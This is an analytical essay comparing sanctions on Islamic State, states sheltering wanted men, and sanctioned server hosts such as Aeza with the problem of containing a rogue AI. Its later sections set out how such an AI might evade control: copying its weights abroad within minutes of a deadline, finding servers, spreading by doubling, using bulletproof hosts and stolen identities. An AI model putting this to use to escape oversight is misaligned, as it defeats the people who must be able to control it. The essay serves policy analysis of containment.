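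The team warns that reliable figures for the number of fighters are hard to get. Its estimate for Iraq and Syria has stayed near 3,000 even though governments have arrested or killed many members. New recruits may account for some of this. The group kept access to a population after it lost its land, because tens of thousands of its members and their relatives were in prisons and camps in north-eastern Syria. When al-Hol, the largest camp, closed in February 2026, between 15,000 and 20,000 people went unaccounted for. Security Council Report says that more than 1,000 of them probably joined Islamic State or other armed groups.

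The group is still deadly, but much less so in Iraq than in Syria. Governments attributed at least 129 attacks in Syria to it between June and November 2025, while its attacks in Iraq that year were at an all-time low. Both findings come from the Monitoring Team's next report, which accompanies the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026). ICSR had expected attacks abroad to continue despite the loss of income, because they tend to be cheap and the attackers often pay the costs themselves.

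### How the remnant raises and moves money

Islamic State still moves most of its money in cash or through hawala. In a hawala transfer, a customer gives cash to one broker, who messages a second broker elsewhere to pay out the same amount, and the two settle up later. No money has to cross a border at the time, and often no bank sees the payment. According to the 2025 United Nations report, newer variants include women carrying cash for the group, brokers keeping their records in the cloud, and exchange offices holding deposits for anyone who arrives with the right password.

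Islamic State increasingly supplements its other funding with cryptocurrency. Members have used a payment service on the messaging app Telegram because it did not check customers' identities, and have experimented with AI-generated documents to get past checks elsewhere. The Afghan branch asks for donations in its magazine, which prints addresses for bitcoin and Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who paid whom. Monero has become harder to use as exchanges have dropped it. In 2025, the branch lost about $100,000 in Monero when police arrested several people and nobody else could open their wallets. An AI that held the keys to its own wallets would not lose money this way, as long as a copy of the keys survived.

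Other branches still hold ground. About two-thirds of all Islamic State and al-Qaeda fighters are now in Africa, according to FDD's *The UN Monitoring Team’s latest report* (2026). The West African branch carried out more than 500 attacks in the first ten months of 2025 and was reinforcing its bases in north-eastern Nigeria. Fighters linked to another branch collect illegal taxes in the country's north-west. In eastern Congo, an affiliate with 600 to 700 fighters funds itself largely by extorting small local businesses. It gets little money from abroad, but a satellite connection lets it convert cryptocurrency into mobile money in the forest.

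Somalia provides a smaller version of the same before-and-after comparison. The Islamic State branch there had 600 to 800 fighters and sent money to others in the region until security forces drove it from much of its mountain base in 2025. By the end of the year it had 200 to 300 fighters. It could no longer collect money at three ports that security forces now guarded, and local businesses stopped cooperating. Affiliates that had relied on its payments began kidnapping people for ransoms of $50 to $100. As in Iraq and Syria, losing land cut the branch's income sharply, but savings and what remained of its businesses kept it from collapsing at once.

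According to a United Nations report from early 2025, the main organisation had told its affiliates to live on their own revenue. In August 2026, Security Council Report described the movement's income as mainly local, with more kidnapping and more use of cryptocurrency. So even without its territory, the group takes money mostly from people its members can threaten in person.

### How much of this applies to an AI

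Armies took the territory, so the collapse in income is not evidence that sanctions work. It isn't good evidence that they fail either, because sanctions had so little income to act on before 2017, and they have hardly been at full strength since. France complained in February 2026 that the Security Council's committee had added only one name to its sanctions list in three years. The list did not include either of the two deputy leaders killed in 2025 and 2026, although the ban on funding the group also covers money for its leaders. According to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, the Monitoring Team now wants the list to include digital-currency details. The American list already includes them.

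The fall in manpower is an even worse guide to what would happen to an AI. When a commander dies, the group loses his years of experience. According to the UN Security Council report, Islamic State lost four of its nine provincial leaders and five of its seven branch heads in Iraq, and found it increasingly hard to fill senior posts. An AI could recover all its abilities from a single stored copy of its weights, provided it found hardware to run on. Destroying nine-tenths of its copies might therefore set it back only until it replaced the machines. Islamic State has not rebuilt its old strength in Iraq or Syria in the more than seven years since Baghuz.

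Governments could not weaken a rogue AI by taking away its taxpayers, since it would never have had any. It might still extort money through ransomware, which needs no territory, but a company can restore its files from backups instead of paying. If the company does pay, the money usually passes through an exchange that may recognise the wallet. People in Mosul had to pay repeatedly because armed men controlled the streets. No AI has that kind of hold over anyone, so it would have to keep finding new victims or customers, and any of these outsiders could report it.

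This weakens the argument from sanctioned states. Outlaws with territory can withstand sanctions partly because much of their income never passes through anyone who enforces the sanctions. North Korea needed tolerant governments to turn its largest thefts into usable money, but Islamic State raised comparable sums without a patron because it could take money and spend it in the same place. An AI would lack this protection. It would have to earn all its money from outsiders and then buy computing power from other outsiders, which would give banks, exchanges and hosting companies two chances to stop it.

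They would still have to recognise the AI. What remains of Islamic State has shown that small payments can get through for years when brokers and apps don't check identities, and an AI might need only small payments. At $210,000 a year, the group's $10 million reserve would rent an eight-chip server for nearly 48 years. But the group can feed and pay its fighters with cash in a Syrian town, whereas an AI would need someone to convert cash into a payment that a hosting company accepts.

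## Sudan, Afghanistan and Libya: sanctions on states that sheltered wanted men

If a state sheltered a rogue AI, other governments would have to coerce that state into giving it up. Between 1992 and 2000, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on three governments it accused of sheltering men wanted for terrorism. The table lists the council's demands on Sudan separately from American pressure on Sudan over Osama bin Laden.

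| Host | Demand | Measures | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Hand over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing | Flight ban and arms embargo from April 1992, partial asset freeze from December 1993 | Seven years | Libya sent both men to a court in the Netherlands |
| Sudan (UN) | Extradite three suspects in an attempt to kill Egypt's president, and stop sheltering terrorists | Smaller embassies and travel limits for officials from May 1996 | Over five years | Sudan never handed the men over, and the council lifted the sanctions |
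| Sudan (United States) | Expel bin Laden | Economic sanctions from 1993, withdrawal of diplomats in February 1996 | About half a year from the first known talks | Bin Laden moved to Afghanistan |
| Afghanistan under the Taliban | Hand over bin Laden | Flight ban and asset freeze from November 1999, arms embargo from January 2001 | Almost two years | The Taliban refused, and an American-led invasion overthrew them |

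### Libya and the Lockerbie suspects

In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. Three years later, American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Lamin Khalifah Fhimah. The UN Security Council asked Libya to cooperate in January 1992. Ten weeks later, the Council complained that Libya had still not responded fully and passed Resolution 748, which stopped flights to and from the country and sales of aircraft parts. In November 1993, it added a freeze on Libyan state funds abroad but exempted oil revenue. The exemption spared most of Libya's income, since oil brought in nearly all of its export earnings.

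Libya refused to send the men to Scotland or the United States and proposed a trial in a neutral country. Britain and the United States rejected this until August 1998, when they accepted a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. By then both sides had reasons to settle. Libya had spent six years without international flights, and the sanctions were starting to weaken because African governments had announced that they would stop observing the flight ban. The suspects arrived in April 1999, and the council suspended the sanctions at once. The court later convicted Megrahi and acquitted Fhimah.

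Libya is the clearest success of the three, though it was slow and took a concession from both sides. It helped that anyone could check whether Libya had complied by seeing whether the two men were in the courtroom. A government that agreed to give up an AI could switch off the machines but keep a copy of the weights on a few hard drives. Foreign governments would also have to demand inspections of data centres, which is more intrusive than demanding two arrests, and even inspectors could not prove that no copy was left.

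### What the council asked of Sudan, and why bin Laden left

In June 1995, gunmen tried to kill the Egyptian president, Hosni Mubarak, in Addis Ababa. Ethiopia said that three of the suspects were in Sudan. In Resolution 1054 of April 1996, the UN Security Council demanded that Sudan extradite the three and stop sheltering terrorists. It imposed mild sanctions, which required other countries to reduce the staff of Sudanese embassies and restrict visits by Sudanese officials and soldiers. The resolution doesn't mention Osama bin Laden, who had lived in Sudan for several years.

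Sudan replied that it could not comply. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *3690th Meeting* (1996), in August, Sudan's ambassador said that one suspect had fled before Ethiopia passed on his details and another had given interviews from Afghanistan. The ambassador thought the third did not exist, and asked, "How can you give what you do not have?" Britain was convinced that Sudan knew where the men were, and argued that if Sudan had helped any of them leave, it still had to help bring them to trial. Russia objected that the demands were vague and partly beyond Sudan's powers. With China and Russia abstaining, the council approved a ban on Sudanese airlines that could start after 90 days, but it never brought the ban into force.

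A host accused of sheltering an AI could give the same answer as Sudan, and outsiders would find it harder to judge than the council did, since the council had the suspects' names and some descriptions. The AI might be there without the government's knowledge, or it might have moved on.

Bin Laden's departure from Sudan began separately from the council's resolutions. Sudanese officials were already discussing his expulsion with Saudi Arabia in late 1995, before the council had passed any resolutions on Sudan, according to *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter in the final report of the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. The American ambassador encouraged the Sudanese, but Saudi Arabia did not want bin Laden back. The United States had not charged him with anything, so it had no legal basis for asking Sudan to hand him over.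 A Sudanese minister later claimed that Sudan had offered him to the Americans, but the commission found no credible evidence of this.

The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement No. 5* describes the pressure on Sudan. The United States had listed it as a state sponsor of terrorism in 1993, which brought economic sanctions, and withdrew its diplomats in February 1996. Sudanese officials then began asking how they could improve relations. American officials gave them eight demands, but on bin Laden they asked only for information about his contacts. In May, bin Laden and his associates flew to Afghanistan in a leased airliner, and about two days later Sudan told the United States that he had left.

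The UN measures may have added to this pressure. Sudan's ambassador told the council that his government had expelled foreigners, including Arab veterans of the war in Afghanistan, to comply. But talks about bin Laden had started months before the first resolution, so the UN measures can't be the main explanation.

American officials got the expulsion they wanted, but nobody had arranged for another country to arrest bin Laden. The head of the CIA unit that followed him thought the move was lucky, because the agency had useful contacts in Afghanistan. In the longer run it worked out badly. Bin Laden had left Sudan, whose government wanted to end its isolation, for Afghanistan, where isolation had little effect on the rulers. Al-Qaeda lost some time in the move, but it rebuilt and in August 1998 bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania.

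Expelling an AI would be worse still, because its weights could be copied elsewhere while the original stayed where it was. Copying 700 gigabytes of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about an hour and a half. The AI could only run where there was suitable hardware, but a government that merely told the host to get rid of it would probably be helping it spread. The government would have to demand that the host cut the machines off from the network without warning and then let others examine them.

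### The Taliban's refusal

The Taliban took Kabul in September 1996, and only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognised their government. Saudi Arabia came closest to getting bin Laden out. In the summer of 1998, its intelligence chief, Prince Turki bin Faisal, used threats and possibly bribes to get the Taliban to promise to hand him over. In September the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, broke that promise. Saudi Arabia ended its official aid to the Taliban and expelled their representatives.

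In October 1999, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1267, which demanded that the Taliban deliver bin Laden to a country where he would face justice. The vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands That Taliban Turn Over Usama bin Laden* (1999), and a flight ban and asset freeze would begin on 14 November if the Taliban did not comply. At the end of the year, the Taliban's council of ministers unanimously agreed to stand by bin Laden. A year later, Resolution 1333 added an arms embargo and other measures.

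The 9/11 Commission's staff found no visible effect of either resolution on Omar, who had no interest in foreign trade and refused to meet non-Muslims. They suggested that the arms embargo failed because Pakistan kept sending military aid. American diplomats concluded in April 2001 that Pakistan was not concerned about complying. The United States also spent about two years asking the Emirates, one of the Taliban's few links to the outside world, to enforce the flight ban, but achieved little.

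Libya and the Taliban differed most in how much they needed from abroad. Libya sold oil, bought machinery and wanted its airline to fly. The Taliban government had little to lose from sanctions, and a neighbour supplied the weapons it cared about. Anyone who hosted an AI at scale would be at least as vulnerable to sanctions as Libya was, since a large data centre needs imported chips, spare parts, a great deal of electricity and a good network connection. But a few servers, at 10 kilowatts each, could run from a diesel generator and a satellite link in a country as isolated as Afghanistan was in 1999.

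### How often sanctions change a target's policy

The measured success rate of sanctions depends on what researchers count. The best-known study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, covers 204 attempts since the First World War in its third edition, from 2007. It scores each attempt from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got the result it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. An attempt counts as a success if it scores at least 3 on both scales. By this measure, 34 percent succeeded. The rate was about half for modest aims, such as freeing a prisoner, and about 30 percent for most larger ones.

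The political scientist Robert Pape thought even this was far too generous. He accepted only five of the 40 successes in an earlier edition, and argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others.

The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset has 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that the sender never carried out. Between a quarter and two-fifths of the sanctions actually imposed succeeded, depending on whether researchers count only cases where the target gave in at least partly or also include negotiated settlements. Many of the cases are trade disputes between friendly countries, which are easier to settle than a demand to give up an ally. But governments willing to give in often do so when threatened, so the sanctions that take effect are disproportionately the hard cases.

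The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of scholars, studied only UN sanctions since 1991 and judged each purpose separately. It counted sanctions as a success only if the result scored well on a five-point scale and the sanctions had made a real contribution to it. By that standard, UN sanctions changed the target's behaviour in about 10 percent of episodes and constrained what it could do in about 28 percent. Constraining a target is close to denial, so UN sanctions seem to have worked better for denial than for coercion.

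These figures mostly describe governments and other political leaders, who can end the pressure by conceding. They answer to people whom sanctions hurt, such as ministers who can't travel, businesses that lose customers and soldiers who want spare parts. The rates are therefore a rough guide to how a host state would behave, and suggest it would refuse more often than not. None of the datasets includes an AI, so the rates can't be used to predict how an AI without a host would respond.

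### Whether the AI itself would respond

Sanctions might also put pressure directly on the AI. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) gives economic reasons to think so. It models an AI that places no value on human welfare and wants something people own, which it can buy or steal. If it steals, people decide whether it is worth taking the goods back and punishing the AI, for instance with fines, a cap on its electricity and computing power, or the loss of its internet access. The AI moves first, so it has to predict their response.

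Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the AI wants chips that are worth $100,000 to it and cost $60,000.

- If it buys them, it gains $40,000.
- If it steals them and nobody reacts, it gains $100,000, and the owner loses $60,000.
- If it steals them and people respond, it loses the chips and another $50,000.

If recovery and punishment cost people $20,000, they will respond, because ignoring the theft would cost them $60,000. The AI can foresee this, so it compares a gain of $40,000 with a loss of $50,000 and buys the chips instead of stealing them. If a response costs $90,000, people will put up with the theft, so the AI steals. In Thompson's terms, the sanction is credible only if the harm from the theft is greater than the cost of punishing it.

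The argument doesn't need the AI to have human motives. Whatever it wants, it will get more of it by choosing the means that use up the fewest resources, and a credible sanction makes stealing a worse option than buying. Thompson also accepts that people would tolerate some thefts because punishing them would be too burdensome. An AI that wants only one server could therefore steal computing power in amounts too small to be worth pursuing. Governments might punish small thefts anyway to discourage the next one, but the model has only one round, so it can't capture this effect.

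The model also assumes that people always know who the thief is. If they catch the AI with probability *p*, theft brings it an average of $100,000 − $150,000*p*, which is less than the $40,000 from buying only when *p* is above 40 percent. North Korea's hackers are much less likely than that to be caught, and an AI using stolen identities might be too.

Isolation would give the AI more reason to steal. If every seller refuses to deal with it, it can no longer buy the chips and must either steal them or go without. With the same numbers, stealing is now the better choice unless the AI expects to be caught more than two-thirds of the time. An AI that will stop running without the chips has even less reason to hold back. So the model supports threatening an AI with sanctions while it can still get what it needs lawfully, but gives little support for cutting it off completely and expecting it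 to behave.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, expect coercion to fail against a highly capable AI outside human control. Deterrence needs an opponent that notices threats, weighs the costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and they doubt that such an AI would do so. Once it can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, they think that "economic sanctions, legal liability, even kinetic force" may lose their effect.

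This argument combines two claims, that the AI would not care about punishment and that governments could not inflict any. The first seems doubtful for the AI they describe, which tries to preserve itself and so has something to lose. The second is more plausible, and Thompson agrees with them here, limiting the model of sanctions to a moderately powerful AI because a much stronger one could evade or undo any punishment. So the disagreement is mostly about how strong the AI is. Governments could still punish an AI that rents servers and depends on other people's electricity.

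Thompson thinks people would keep some leverage even over the stronger kind of AI, since it cannot steal what nobody has made yet. If people produced only enough to live on, a patient AI would have to pay in advance for anything more. The equivalent for a rogue AI would be chipmakers withholding their next chips, but any one of them could profit by selling anyway.

A different objection comes from law. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) points out that penalties work through self-interest, which AI agents may not have, and that agents often do harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty. Kolt is writing about agents that work for users. Thompson has a reasonable answer for a rogue AI that plans and buys things, since a fine leaves it with less to spend on its goal. But a badly made agent that copies itself without tracking its costs would not respond to a fine. There might also be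 no useful target for a fine, because punishing one copy need not matter to the rest.

A rational AI would have a reason to stop stealing if it would otherwise lose its servers, but no reason to submit to deletion when the threatened punishment is also deletion. Libya gave up its suspects partly because it could expect relief from sanctions once they were in the Netherlands. Few governments could promise to leave a rogue AI alone in return for good behaviour, and the AI would be unwise to believe them. Coercion might therefore reduce the harm an AI does while at large, but it is unlikely to bring the AI back under control. Generous and colleagues recommend monitoring, keeping defensive plans out of AI training data, and preparing teams and equipment in advance, none of which depends on the AI's cooperation.

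### Would any state shelter an AI?

A capable AI could steal money, break into foreign networks or design weapons, and might offer to do so for a government in return for protection. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an openly speculative essay, describes a scenario in which AIs get a safe headquarters by winning human allies or making a deal with a government. There they could build up enough weapons that other countries would hesitate to attack.

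Bin Laden was useful to his hosts in much the same way. The 9/11 Commission reports evidence that he spent large sums helping the Taliban. Pakistan's army tolerated him partly because his camps also trained fighters for Kashmir, which both Pakistan and India claim.

A state could also become a host by not checking who rents servers there. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expects countries to compete for AI companies that want to avoid regulation, as Panama and Liberia compete to register ships. Nussbaum does not discuss rogue AIs, but one could rent a server in such a country as easily as any other customer. The government would become a patron only if it learned about the AI and still did nothing, as China has done with some of North Korea's money launderers. A country that wanted only the fees would probably give in once sanctions threatened to cost it more than it earned.

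Fear of a rogue AI would discourage states from sheltering it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that leaders who understood those dangers would not build a superintelligence, because they don't want to be destroyed. Even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. The argument is about states that build a superintelligence, but it seems stronger for states that shelter a rogue AI. A builder can at least hope to stay in control, whereas a host would be taking in a system that had already escaped someone else's control.

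The host could also get much of the benefit more safely by running a freely available model that it controls. Generous and colleagues note that such models are not far behind those of the leading companies. A rogue AI would be worth the risk only if it were much more capable, which would also give its host more reason to fear it.

But rulers can misjudge a danger. American officials warned the Taliban that the United States would hold them responsible for any further attack and might respond with military force. Intelligence reports described arguments among the Taliban over whether bin Laden could stay. Omar let him stay anyway and lost power. A ruler who was short of money or believed the AI was loyal could make the same mistake. A rogue AI would need only one government to shelter it, though most therefore seem unlikely to do so deliberately.

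### Force instead of sanctions

On 10 September 2001, senior American officials agreed on a plan for Afghanistan. An envoy would give the Taliban another chance to expel bin Laden. If that failed, the United States would increase diplomatic pressure and encourage Afghan groups to attack al-Qaeda's bases. It would try to overthrow the Taliban only if they still refused. One official expected the plan to take about three years.

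The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and the United States began bombing Afghanistan within four weeks. The Taliban lost Kabul in November and Kandahar, their last stronghold, in December. Pakistan, which had resisted years of American requests, changed sides when the United States told it to choose. But bin Laden escaped across the border, and American forces did not find and kill him in Pakistan until 2011.

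In some ways, an AI's host would be easier to attack. A data centre can't be hidden in the mountains as a man can, and it stops working when it loses power. Governments that thought an AI endangered everyone might also act without waiting for a disaster. *If Anyone Builds It* calls for a treaty against superintelligence that its members would enforce, after clear warning, by military action if necessary. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

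A clear threat is useful against a government, but it also alerts the AI. Resolution 1267 gave the Taliban a month to comply. An AI with somewhere else to run could copy itself abroad in the first few hours of such a deadline, and bombing would then destroy only the machines it had left behind. An attack without warning might catch it, but would give the host government no chance to comply peacefully.

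Force is also hardest to use where an AI would find the most computing power. No government would lightly bomb a data centre in China, Russia or the United States, since all three have nuclear weapons. Countries that could be attacked at less risk mostly have fewer chips, so an AI sheltering there would be less able to expand. A nuclear-armed state with its own supply of chips would be the hardest host to coerce through sanctions or force. It would also have the least need for a rogue AI, because it could build its own.

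## Aeza and Autistici/Inventati: sanctions on server operators

Companies own most of the machines a rogue AI could run on, so governments would more often have to pressure a company than a state. The United States has already sanctioned people who run servers because of how others used those servers. Aeza, a Russian provider that rents servers to criminals, was still online more than a year after the United States sanctioned it in July 2025. Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that gave activists free email and websites, announced its closure eleven days after it was sanctioned in August 2026.

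### How Aeza changed names

Aeza Group, founded in 2021 and based in St Petersburg, sells bulletproof hosting. Bulletproof hosts ignore the complaints from victims that would usually lead an ordinary hosting company to disconnect a customer, and they try to keep the servers running. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, Aeza hosted ransomware and password-stealing programs, as well as BlackSprut, a Russian online drug market. Russian authorities arrested two of Aeza's three owners over BlackSprut in April 2025, and the third took over. On 1 July, the Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, three connected companies and four of its leaders.

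Aeza responded to the sanctions mostly with paperwork. A hosting company holds blocks of IP addresses, the numbers that computers use to find one another. It also needs a network number, which tells other networks where to send traffic for those addresses. RIPE NCC, a registry in the Netherlands, records who holds these addresses and network numbers in Europe and the Middle East. If a new company takes over an address block on paper, the servers using it can stay in the same racks.

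Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* traces the first moves. Silent Push, another security company, tracked the growth of Hypercore's network, and The Record reported the later designations.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | The United States designates Aeza |
| Within 24 hours | Aeza starts moving its American address blocks to Smart Digital Ideas, a Serbian company |
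| 3–4 July | Hypercore, a British company, appears and receives a block that Smart Digital Ideas had held for one day |
| 7 July | Smart Digital Ideas gets its own network number |
| 10 July | Hypercore gets a network number too |
| 20 July | More of Aeza's address blocks start moving to Hypercore |
| 19 September | Britain designates Aeza International, Aeza's British company |
| November | The United States designates Hypercore, Smart Digital Ideas, an Uzbek front company, Aeza's new director and another employee |

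*Немецкий политик оказался владельцем сербской фирмы, помогавшей Aeza Group обходить санкции* (Antipov, 2026) summarises an investigation which found that a German citizen, now a town councillor, had registered the Serbian company in Belgrade in October 2022 as a computer wholesaler. The company's entry in the address registry dates from a few hours after the American announcement, so Aeza seems to have had a company ready to use. The owner may not have known what Aeza was using it for.

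Stark Industries, another host of this kind, had time to prepare for EU sanctions because its owners learned of them from press reports about 12 days before the announcement, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025). The owners moved much of their address space to a new Moldovan company, but investigators connected the new company to the old one because both used the same phone number.

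Aeza was careless too. Aeza International, which the United States had designated six days earlier, was publicly listed as the sponsor of Smart Digital Ideas' network number. Private researchers noticed the new companies within days or weeks, but the American government took more than four months to designate them. Aeza only had to fill in forms, while governments have to collect evidence that will hold up in court and, in this case, coordinate with allies.

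### The companies that kept Aeza connected

A host that changes its name still needs a larger network to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. In 2024, before the sanctions, one such supplier, the British company DataCamp, ended its contract with Aeza after a report on Aeza's part in Doppelgänger, a Russian disinformation campaign that imitates news sites. Aeza replaced DataCamp with aurologic, a carrier in the German town of Langen.

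Recorded Future found that about half of Aeza International's address blocks still reached the internet through aurologic in autumn 2025. Aurologic's chief executive argued that Aeza Group was not its "contractual customer" and that aurologic followed German law. The second argument was probably strong, because the EU had not designated Aeza, which could therefore keep operating there, according to VSquare. The European Commission would not comment on whether that would change. The US Treasury had warned that foreigners could also face penalties for some dealings with Aeza, but the warning evidently did not make aurologic stop.

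A year later, Qurium, a Swedish foundation that protects news websites, returned to the case in *Sanctioned, Still Connected*. Antipov (2026) describes its findings in *Семь бед — один ребрендинг*. Aeza's main network had about 6,400 addresses at the end of 2022. By September 2026, Aeza International and a related network, NetCrafters, were using more than 137,000. Qurium identified eleven legal entities that held more than two-thirds of these addresses. Carriers had continued to serve address blocks after the blocks were transferred on paper to another company.

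Some of that growth came before the sanctions, and Qurium did not show that all the addresses serve criminals. No one outside Aeza knows how much the sanctions hurt it through lost customers or higher prices. The number of addresses is good evidence that Aeza stayed connected, but weak evidence that the sanctions did no harm.

Aeza might have found it harder to hand its address blocks to Smart Digital Ideas if the EU had sanctioned it at the same time as the United States. RIPE NCC has to follow EU sanctions but not American ones, though it checks the American list because Dutch banks care about it. In September 2026 it froze the records of 28 Russian holders under EU sanctions, according to Domain Brief's *Das RIPE NCC friert erstmals Adressen vieler russischer Inhaber ein*. A holder whose records are frozen can't receive new addresses or transfer existing ones, but can keep using those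 it has. Aeza's companies have also used addresses borrowed from an Iranian state research organisation, and freezing Aeza's own records would not have affected those.

### What Autistici/Inventati lost

Autistici/Inventati started in Milan in March 2001 with an old bank server. Its founders wanted many independent servers, so that no single police raid could silence everyone, according to a history of the collective republished in Lee's *The Server Called Paranoia* (2026). In 2004 and 2005, Italian authorities seized servers it used, but it kept operating. You and Hage report in *Siamo tutti Autistici* that by 2026 it hosted about 16,000 mailboxes, 10,000 blogs, 5,500 mailing lists and 1,500 websites.

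On 26 August 2026, the United States designated the collective as a global terrorist. It accused the collective of supplying technology to violent antifascist groups and to the PKK, a Kurdish armed group already under sanctions. The collective rejects the accusation. Autistici/Inventati's *Press Release* (2026) notes that an American listing does not automatically ban anything in Italy or the rest of the EU. A temporary licence gave people who had dealings with the collective until 25 September to end them.

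Its suppliers acted much sooner. Two days after the listing, the collective's main .org domain stopped working. The servers were still on, but browsers could no longer look up their addresses. Technical records suggest that the block was at the .org registry, which an American nonprofit runs. The registry has not said publicly that it acted because of the sanctions.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Italian hosting collective Autistici/Inventati is shutting down after a US terrorist designation* that the collective also lost its payment processor and its bank within the first week. The bank, Banca Etica, condemned the sanctions as political. Whittaker (2026) reports in *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions* that the bank suspended the account anyway because it thought refusing would put its survival at risk. So the designation worked on an Italian bank that did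 not want to comply and was not under American jurisdiction in any ordinary sense.

The collective repaired some of the damage. Its email was working again on the day the domain failed, according to Autistici/Inventati's *Keep the Internet free* (2026), and within a week it had a campaign website on a new domain. It still had working servers on 6 September, when it announced that it would shut down. According to Autistici/Inventati's *A/I shuts down* (2026), it made this decision because the volunteers did not want their work to bring legal or financial trouble on users and others close to them.

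Domani's *Si chiude la storia di Autistici/Inventati* reported that the collective's services would end at midnight on 18 September, a week before the licence expired. According to You and Hage, anyone with financial, material or technological links to the collective has risked American penalties since 25 September. On 28 September, Roth (2026), who had started a blog on the collective's platform 19 years earlier, wrote in *Es ist immer noch viel zu still* that the platform was closed.

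There was no police raid, arrest or court order. According to Whittaker, American officials have reportedly sought access to the collective's servers in the Netherlands. They need the Dutch authorities' help because a sanctions listing does not give anyone the right to enter a data centre.

### Why one host closed and the other did not

Anyone who wanted to stop serving Autistici/Inventati could easily identify it. It had a registered association, an address near Pisa, one well-known domain and an account at an Italian bank. Aeza spread its IP addresses over at least eleven legal entities, so a carrier that dropped one entity might still be serving others.

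Aeza survived partly by hiding, but also because some carriers didn't mind serving it or thought nobody would punish them. The American and British governments have both designated Aeza International under that name, yet it was still one of the two networks Qurium counted in September 2026. At least some carriers must have known whom they were serving, or could have found out in a few minutes.

The two hosts also differ in ways unrelated to hiding. Aeza is in Russia and makes money from customers who expect it to break rules. Autistici/Inventati was run by unpaid volunteers in a country whose banks depend on access to dollars. Its terrorism listing also frightens suppliers more than Aeza's cybercrime listing does. Two cases are too few to tell how much each difference mattered.

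If a rogue AI rented servers from a law-abiding company, the company would probably remove it even without a sanctions designation. Banca Etica gave up a customer it sympathised with, and few hosting companies would sympathise with a rogue AI. A bulletproof host might keep the AI as long as it paid, but may not have the right machines. Ransomware operators and password thieves mostly need cheap servers, and 137,000 addresses can all belong to machines without AI chips. The AI might use a host like Aeza to store a copy of its weights or disguise where its traffic comes from, but still have to run somewhere else.

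An AI might also be harder to frighten than the Italian volunteers, who stopped because of what could happen to their friends and users. This kind of pressure would work only if the AI had similar attachments. But its human suppliers would have bank accounts and families to worry about, so sanctions could still affect them.

A listed person can lose digital services very quickly. Whittaker describes how Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, lost an Amazon account and the use of a credit card after the United States listed members of the court. An AI that relied entirely on accounts in its own name would lose nearly everything at once. But an AI in hiding would not open accounts in its own name, because it could take on other identities more easily than Prost could.

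### A relocation example

Suppose a rogue AI's weights take up one terabyte, somewhat more than DeepSeek's R1. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. Real transfers are somewhat slower, but this hardly matters for what follows.

The copy is useless until it is on a machine that can run it. To answer at normal speed, a model has to fit in the fast memory attached to the AI chips, with some room left for the text it is processing. The table shows how many eight-chip servers one copy would need with each of three generations of Nvidia chips.

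| Chip | Fast memory per server | Servers needed for one copy | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | 2 | 280 GB |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 1 | 128 GB |
| B300 | About 2,300 GB | 1 | About 1,300 GB |

One H200 server would be tight, because long or simultaneous tasks quickly use up the remaining 128 gigabytes of memory. An AI doing a lot of paid work might therefore use two. One server with newer chips is plenty. The AI could also compress its weights, with some loss of quality, or run very slowly on an ordinary server with enough main memory. So a single copy needs only one or two specialised machines, but not every hosting company has them.

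How long it takes to get these machines depends on the seller. Small rental sites may provide an eight-chip server within minutes if one is free. Large cloud companies often make new customers apply to rent their best chips, which can take days, and some ask who the customer is. (The Nvidia case covers how well those checks work.) An AI that breaks into machines instead has to find some that are poorly protected and powerful enough, and whose owner won't notice the extra use. Buying a server could take weeks, and a person would have to install it.

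If the search for a free server takes one week, copying accounts for roughly a thousandth of the total time. Doubling the connection speed would save less than seven minutes, while knowing in advance where to find a server would save a week. Unless the AI already has machines, how fast it can spread depends mainly on how long it takes to find them.

The difference grows with size. Suppose the AI wants to run on 1,000 H200 servers. It doesn't have to send the weights 1,000 times from one place, because each server that has a copy can pass it on. The number of copies doubles with every round:

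1 → 2 → 4 → 8 → … → 1,024 after ten rounds.

Ten rounds of 13 minutes take a little over two hours if every server has a fast enough connection. But the AI would also have to find 8,000 free chips. At the rental price of $3 per chip per hour used earlier, they would cost $24,000 an hour, or about $210 million a year. Very few sellers could fill such an order, and most of them would want to know who the customer was. If an AI that had spread to 1,000 servers had to leave them, it could save its weights almost anywhere in 13 minutes, but it would probably lose most of its computing power for a long time.

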